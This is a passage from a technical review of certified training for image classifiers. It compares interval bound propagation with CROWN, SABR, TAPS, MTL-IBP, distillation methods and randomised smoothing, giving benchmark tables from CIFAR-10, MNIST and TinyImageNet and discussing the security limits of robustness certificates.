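With smoothing, CROWN beats IBP in all four settings. But part of the reversal comes from IBP getting worse, and at the two larger radii smoothed CROWN still does worse than ordinary IBP. The smoothed runs also started from adversarially trained networks and the ordinary ones did not, which makes the two sets of results harder to compare. PGPE also requires a huge amount of computation. One MNIST run took 304 GPU-hours, and some experiments needed more than a week on eight GPUs.

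The second approximation, randomised gradient smoothing (RGS), averages the gradients at just two noisy copies. It is up to 40 times faster than PGPE, but it does not reliably follow the true average when the loss has jumps. On a five-layer CIFAR-10 network with 281,000 parameters at 2/255, IBP reached 45.36% certified accuracy, CROWN without smoothing 53.16% and CROWN with RGS 54.91%. Smoothing added less than two points to CROWN's existing lead of almost eight over IBP. On a wider version with 1.25 million parameters, smoothed CROWN reached 59.34%, three points above the IBP-based method tested on the same network. CROWN's bounds required too much computation for the seven-layer, 17-million-parameter network that the best IBP-based methods use.

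At larger radii, the five-layer network did worse when trained with smoothed CROWN than with IBP, scoring 25.25% against 29.12% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Smoothed CROWN matched IBP only when training started from IBP-trained weights, reaching 29.25%. Balauca and colleagues suspect that large radii leave many more ReLUs uncertain, so a network needs IBP's stronger regularisation before a verifier can certify it. They also say that the paradox may have other causes. A rough loss surface therefore hinders training with tight bounds, but it does not fully explain IBP's lead at large radii.

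### Weights that suit the intervals

IBP has another advantage. Training can change the network until the intervals are no longer loose, as the nearly exact bounds on the 2018 MNIST networks showed. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, studied this with a ratio they call propagation tightness, τ. It is the width of the smallest box that contains all the true outputs, divided by the width of the IBP box. For two linear layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and no ReLU between them, and the same ε for every input, each output has

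τ = (|W₂W₁|1) / (|W₂||W₁|1),

where 1 is a column of ones that adds up the contributions of the inputs. With a single input, this is simply |W₂W₁| / (|W₂||W₁|). The numerator multiplies the matrices first, so positive and negative terms can cancel. The denominator takes absolute values first, as IBP does, so nothing cancels.

Suppose one input x feeds two hidden units that both equal x, so W₁ is a column of two ones. If W₂ = (1, −1), the output is x − x = 0 and the true width is zero, but IBP adds the widths of the two units and gets 4ε, so τ = 0. If W₂ = (1, 1), the output is 2x, and the true width and the IBP width are both 4ε, so τ = 1. IBP is exact for two linear layers whenever the products of the weights along all paths from the same input to the same output have the same sign.

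Such agreement between signs severely restricts the network. Suppose every hidden unit connects to every input and output. If one output rises with both x₁ and x₂, and a second output rises with x₁, then the second must also rise with x₂. With ten inputs and ten outputs, only 19 of the 100 signs in the combined matrix can be chosen freely. A network under this restriction can represent fewer functions, which would explain why IBP training lowers clean accuracy. IBP regularises heavily too, so over-regularisation alone does not distinguish it from Wong's method, but IBP's restrictions also tighten its own bound.

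Mao's team proved that IBP training moves linear networks in this direction, under assumptions about how the weights change. They then measured τ in ReLU networks. The table covers a four-layer CIFAR-10 network and includes COLT, an earlier method that trains with a tight linear relaxation, and SABR, a later method that propagates only a small box inside the allowed range. The accuracies for COLT come from earlier literature.

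| Method | ε | Clean accuracy | τ | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 81.2% | 0.001 | not reported |
| COLT | 2/255 | 78.4% | 0.009 | 60.7% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 69.3% | 0.007 | not reported |
| COLT | 8/255 | 51.7% | 0.057 | 26.7% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 48.2% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

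Clean accuracy falls as τ rises. At 2/255 this loss isn't worthwhile, since COLT, with a τ close to zero, certifies nine points more than IBP. At 8/255 IBP is ahead by four points. A separate experiment on a three-layer network found the same crossover, with high τ reducing certified accuracy at radii up to 0.005 and raising it from 0.01 upwards. This accounts for the radius effect in Lee's table and for the limits of smoothing. At a small radius, a verifier can certify a network that does not suit intervals, so a tight training bound works better if the optimiser can optimise it effectively. At a large radius, the simplification that IBP imposes becomes useful in itself.

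The theory also predicts how a network's shape affects tightness. In a linear network with random weights, τ shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the width, reaching about 0.056 at 500 neurons. It shrinks exponentially with depth. Rescaling the weights does not change τ, so the initialisation from Shi's team keeps the intervals from growing but does not make them more accurate relative to the true outputs. Since depth reduces tightness much more than width does, IBP training should work best in wide networks of moderate depth. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the share of training images that IBP certified peaked at seven layers and then fell, while widening a seven-layer network kept raising it, by less each time. Across three datasets, wider networks also improved certified test accuracy, usually by less than a point, in every case except plain IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

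By 2026, Mao and colleagues had formalised all of the paper's proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, but most of the theorems concern linear networks. In a ReLU network, the set of active units changes with the input, so the team computes τ locally, treating the network as linear around one image. This is exact only when the box is small enough. On a small MNIST network trained at ε = 0.05, the local figure was within 0.5% of the exact τ up to the training radius and 2.2% off at twice that radius. Measurements like these support the claim that IBP training raises τ in ReLU networks, but there is no general proof.

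### What IBP-certifiable networks can represent

Even if IBP works only on restricted networks, in one sense no task is beyond it. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves that for any continuous function on a bounded, closed region and any error δ above zero, there is a ReLU network whose IBP bounds on every input box are within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the theorem to a broad class of other activation functions.

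IBP's bounds depend on how a network computes a function, as well as on the function itself. For example, one function equals 1 for negative inputs, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. For inputs between 0 and 2, IBP gives bounds of −1 and 2 if the function is written as 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), but the exact bounds, 0 and 1, if it is written as ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)). According to Baader and colleagues, when training fails to find an accurate, certifiable version of a robust network, either the network was too small or the optimiser failed.

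The network required could be enormous, though. The proof lays a fine grid over the input space and builds the function from small bumps on it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so even two grid steps per value would give 2³⁰⁷² cells. The theorem provides no practical limit on the network's size and no way to find its weights by training.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*. They considered three points on a line at −2, 0 and 2, with the middle one in a different class from the other two. An ideal classifier would be robust around each point at every radius below 1, where the regions meet. ReLU networks can achieve this, but the team proved that IBP cannot certify it in full for any ReLU network. For networks with a single hidden layer, nine points with the same spacing and alternating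 classes are enough to make certification impossible even at a radius of 0.5.

The two theorems are compatible because the first allows a small error. For any fixed radius below 1, such as 0.99, there is a deep enough network that IBP can certify on the three points, but no single network works for every radius up to the boundary. Mirman and colleagues present their result as explaining the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy, but benchmarks test one fixed radius, and the three-point theorem doesn't rule out success at a fixed radius as long as there is some space between the classes.

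*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) showed that tighter relaxations can exactly analyse some one-variable functions that IBP cannot, and can leave exponentially more networks to choose from for the same function. With several input variables, however, even the tightest relaxation that treats each neuron separately cannot give exact results for some simple functions, including ones that are convex and never decrease.

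## How far have later methods improved on interval bound propagation?

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the best methods built on IBP now reach a certified accuracy about nine percentage points higher than that of a well-tuned IBP network. At 8/255 the gain is less than one point, though their accuracy on unperturbed images is also several points higher. Most of these methods keep IBP in the training loss but reduce its influence. The measurements of propagation tightness suggested that training on IBP alone restricts the weights more than is necessary for a strong verifier to certify the network, especially at small radii.

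### Training between PGD and IBP

Since 2022, the leading methods have used training losses that lie between PGD's lower bound on the worst-case loss and IBP's upper bound. These losses are unsound because they can fall below the true worst case.

*Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) introduced SABR, which runs IBP on only a small part of the allowed range. For each training image, SABR uses a PGD attack to find a harmful point and places a box of radius λε around it, moving the centre inwards if the box would extend beyond the allowed range. It then runs IBP on that box. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary IBP training, and a λ near 0 gives adversarial training.

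In the two-unit network from the first section at ε = 0.4, the true maximum of the score difference is −0.2 and IBP gives +0.6. If PGD returns (0.5, 0.1), one of the worst points, and λ = 0.1, SABR's box has radius 0.04 and its centre moves to (0.5, 0.14). The first unit is then at most 0.44 and the second at least 0.56, so SABR's estimate is −0.12, which is much closer to the true maximum than IBP's. In a larger network the estimate could also be too low, because PGD may miss the worst point and the small box may not contain it.

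SABR networks keep more of their ReLUs active than IBP networks do. On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 2/255, Müller's team found that an unperturbed image activates 26.2% of the ReLUs in an IBP network, 35.9% in a SABR network and 36.5% in a PGD-trained network. The SABR network is still far easier to verify than the PGD network, because IBP's bounds over the full perturbation range leave the state of only 3.67% of its ReLUs uncertain, compared with 65.5% for the PGD network.

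*Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAPS, which divides the network instead of the input range. IBP carries intervals through the early layers, and PGD then searches the resulting box of hidden values for the point that produces the highest loss after the remaining layers. IBP overestimates the worst-case loss because its box is too large, and PGD may underestimate it by missing the worst point, so the two errors partly cancel.

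PGD returns a point, which gives no ordinary gradient for adjusting the ends of the box, so TAPS supplies a substitute. If the point lies at one end of an interval, that end receives the full gradient, and its share falls linearly to zero as the point approaches the middle. On a small network, SABR's average error in estimating the worst-case loss was a sixth of IBP's, and TAPS's was a fifth of SABR's. A variant called STAPS applies TAPS to SABR's small box.

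De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, got similar or better results by simply averaging the two losses. Their MTL-IBP method minimises

L = α · L_IBP + (1 − α) · L_PGD.

Rudy Bunel, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and Robert Stanforth co-wrote both this paper and the 2018 IBP paper, but Gowal was an author only of the earlier one. The formula closely resembles the 2018 objective, with the PGD loss replacing the loss on unperturbed images and a fixed α replacing κ, which changed during training. Gowal's team had already added a PGD term for its best CIFAR-10 result at 8/255.

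The best value of α, the weight on the IBP loss, was around 0.5 at a radius of 8/255 but between 0.001 and 0.01 at 2/255, so at the smaller radius a weight of at most 1% is enough to make the network certifiable. On ImageNet shrunk to 64×64 pixels, a variant that averages the logarithms of the losses reached 13.30% certified accuracy, compared with 6.13% for the 2018 network.

De Palma's team also questioned the reasoning behind SABR and TAPS, which aim to estimate the worst-case loss more accurately. The team compared several losses with a near-exact worst-case loss on held-out CIFAR-10 images. The networks with the best balance of accuracy and robustness came from losses that overestimated the worst case at 2/255 and underestimated it at 8/255. The team concluded that a loss mainly needs expressivity, their term for having a single setting that can move the loss all the way from PGD to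 IBP. SABR also has this property. On TinyImageNet, it performed about as well as the team's own losses once they had tuned it carefully.

### Why the certificates remain valid

An unsound loss affects only the choice of weights. After training, a separate verifier checks the network on each test image over the full allowed range of perturbations. If the loss underestimated the worst case, the verifier will certify fewer images, but it will not certify any wrongly.

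The verifier has to be stronger. Müller's team used a complete verifier called MN-BaB. As λ decreased from 1, the share of images IBP could certify fell quickly, while the share MN-BaB could certify rose at first. IBP-trained networks gained little from the better verifier. Much of the progress since 2018 has therefore depended on better verification software as well as better training.

### One network, retuned

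Published comparisons often mixed different verifiers, training schedules and amounts of tuning. For CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues retuned every method on the same seven-layer convolutional network and ran the MN-BaB verifier for up to 1,000 seconds per image. They also corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Dataset and ε | IBP | SABR | STAPS | MTL-IBP |
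|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.54% / 93.80% | 98.66% / 93.68% | 98.74% / 93.64% | 98.74% / 93.90% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.49% / 55.99% | 77.86% / 63.61% | 77.05% / 64.21% | 78.82% / 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.51% / 35.28% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 51.49% / 35.11% | 54.28% / 35.41% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.77% / 19.82% | 30.58% / 20.96% | 30.63% / 22.31% | 35.97% / 27.73% |

MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is about eight points higher than IBP's on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its certified accuracy is only 0.13 points higher, but its clean accuracy is almost six points higher. All these networks are still poor classifiers by ordinary standards. With ordinary training, the same architecture reaches 91.27% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 37 points more than with MTL-IBP at 8/255.

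Some of the earlier gap between old and new methods arose because the old ones had been tuned less well. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, retuning raised IBP's certified accuracy by 3.14 points over its published score, compared with 1.17 points for MTL-IBP.

The methods also tend to fail on the same images. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, six certified-training methods all failed to certify the same 452 of the 10,000 test images. If their failures had been independent, there would have been almost no such images.

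### Comparing whole trade-off curves

A single pair of scores can still be misleading, because every method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) therefore compared the whole curve of best available trade-offs. A network is on the curve if no other network is better on one measure and at least as good on the other.

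For each method, an automated search ran 300 trials per benchmark, in three runs of 100. It varied κ, α, the warm-up length, the training radius and general hyperparameters such as the learning rate. To save time, it scored the trials with fast, incomplete verifiers and used a complete verifier only on the most promising networks. The table shows one resulting network per method and setting, chosen for comparison with the CTBENCH scores.

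| Dataset and ε | IBP | CROWN-IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 69.18% / 55.99% | 76.33% / 60.94% | 80.15% / 64.44% | 79.87% / 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.98% / 35.35% | 52.47% / 34.41% | 56.06% / 34.26% | 54.18% / 35.27% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 32.12% / 21.60% | 30.82% / 22.20% | 42.10% / 27.42% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

When Kaulen and colleagues merged the methods' curves, only SABR and MTL-IBP remained on the joint curve at the two small radii. SABR generally did best where clean accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP reached the highest certified accuracy. At 8/255, all four methods contributed. IBP and CROWN-IBP made up the part of the curve with the highest clean accuracy, and the differences were modest throughout, so IBP is still competitive at this radius after eight years. CROWN-IBP also improved greatly at 2/255, coming within four points of MTL-IBP's certified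 accuracy without using attacks in training.

Much of the improvement in the two older methods, IBP and CROWN-IBP, came from κ, the weight on the loss for unperturbed images. Shi and colleagues had dropped it from IBP training, and later work did the same. In the new search, κ was among the most important settings for both methods on every benchmark, and the best IBP networks were trained with more weight on unperturbed images than is usual in recent work. Training at a radius larger than the test radius also mattered, as it had in 2018.

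In the 2018 method, Gowal's team typically lowered κ only to 1/2, not to 0 as Kaulen and colleagues say. The new finding therefore supports the original recipe more strongly than their description implies.

The study also found that the field's scores are too high. Researchers commonly choose settings by their results on the test images, and Kaulen's team did the same for its main comparison. When the team instead held out a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images to choose settings, every method's curve was worse at 2/255, and nearly all were worse at 8/255. Training on fewer images may explain part of the drop.

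Verification was also slow. Checking the MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours without changing the final curve. The paper recommends that future work aim for networks that are quick to verify, which was one of IBP's original strengths.

### Learning from an uncertifiable teacher

The newest methods use distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. The teacher is an adversarially trained network, which is more accurate than a certified one but practically impossible to verify. In Alessandro De Palma's *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), the student learns to reproduce the teacher's internal features while also training with a loss closely related to MTL-IBP's. This method, CC-Dist, did worse with teachers trained only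 on unperturbed images.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, which replaces the PGD half of the MTL-IBP loss with a distillation term. The student receives the attacked image and is trained to match the teacher's class probabilities for the unperturbed one. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the student widens the correct class's lead over the others, whereas the teacher's probabilities set a finite target. Melis et al. suggest that this makes the loss smoother.

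| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-Dist | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 43.78% / 27.88% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |

Melis and colleagues report the best certified accuracy of any ReLU network in all three settings, but they compare mainly with the CTBENCH scores. On TinyImageNet, the MTL-IBP network from Kaulen's search has a certified accuracy of 30.67%, about two and a half points higher than AD-CERT, at nearly the same clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT leads the best networks in Kaulen's table by about half a point at each radius, which is about as much as scores varied between repeated runs in Kaulen's study. CC-Dist's high clean accuracy, particularly on TinyImageNet, is a clearer advance than AD-CERT's certified accuracy.

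### Methods without IBP

COLT trains layer by layer and runs attacks inside its linear relaxation of the hidden values. In the comparison of propagation tightness, it beat IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 but lost to it at 8/255.

ℓ∞-distance networks replace the usual neurons with ones that measure the largest gap between their inputs and their weights. No output of such a network can change by more than the largest change to any input value. If the right class leads by more than 2ε, the prediction is therefore certain to hold, and no verifier is necessary. SortNet, a 2022 generalisation, reached 40.39% certified and 54.84% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its lead of four and a half points over AD-CERT is far larger than any difference among the IBP-based methods there. At 2/255, however, it certified only 56.94%, and on TinyImageNet 18.18%. Müller and colleagues add that the design protects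 against only one type of perturbation at a time.

Randomised smoothing works with almost any network. It classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and returns the most common class. If that class has probability at least p₁ and every other class at most p₂, the prediction holds within a radius of

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where σ is the noise level and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, r is about 0.64. This radius usually measures the total (Euclidean) size of the change, so it is not directly comparable with ε. The probabilities are estimates from samples, so the guarantee holds only at a chosen confidence level, such as 99.9%. Classifying an image also takes roughly a hundred times as long.

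### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. A certificate shows that the prediction stays the same within some distance of an input. It does not show that the prediction is correct or that the input is free of tampering, and an adversarial example can have its own certificate. Researchers avoid this problem on benchmarks because they know the true labels, but the operator of a deployed system does not.

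They also point out that attackers need not stay within the chosen limit. Rotating an image slightly can change many pixels by far more than 8/255. Certificates may even help an attacker by revealing where not to search. They fear "security theater", in which users neglect other defences because of the word "guarantee". Müller's team had itself warned that SABR could give practitioners a false sense of security.

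Suppose a system certifies its prediction for an image at radius ε. If an attacker produced that image by changing an original by at most ε, the original lies inside the certified range and has the same prediction, so the attack has failed. An adversarial example can therefore have a certificate only if the attacker moved the image further than the certified radius. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against an attacker known to stay within that radius, and that partial protection is better than none, but they expect users to mistake it for complete protection.

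Evidence on changes outside the certified limit is mixed. Mao and colleagues tested MNIST networks on 15 kinds of image corruption that none of the networks had seen in training. Certified training helped with most of them but made the networks worse at handling brightness changes.

Adversarial training still resists known attacks better than certified training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In CTBENCH, an advanced form of adversarial training called EDAC had 78.95% clean accuracy and withstood strong attacks on 42.48% of the images. MTL-IBP had 54.28% clean accuracy and withstood attacks on 36.02%, but 35.41% of the images were certified robust. For the EDAC network, the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images.
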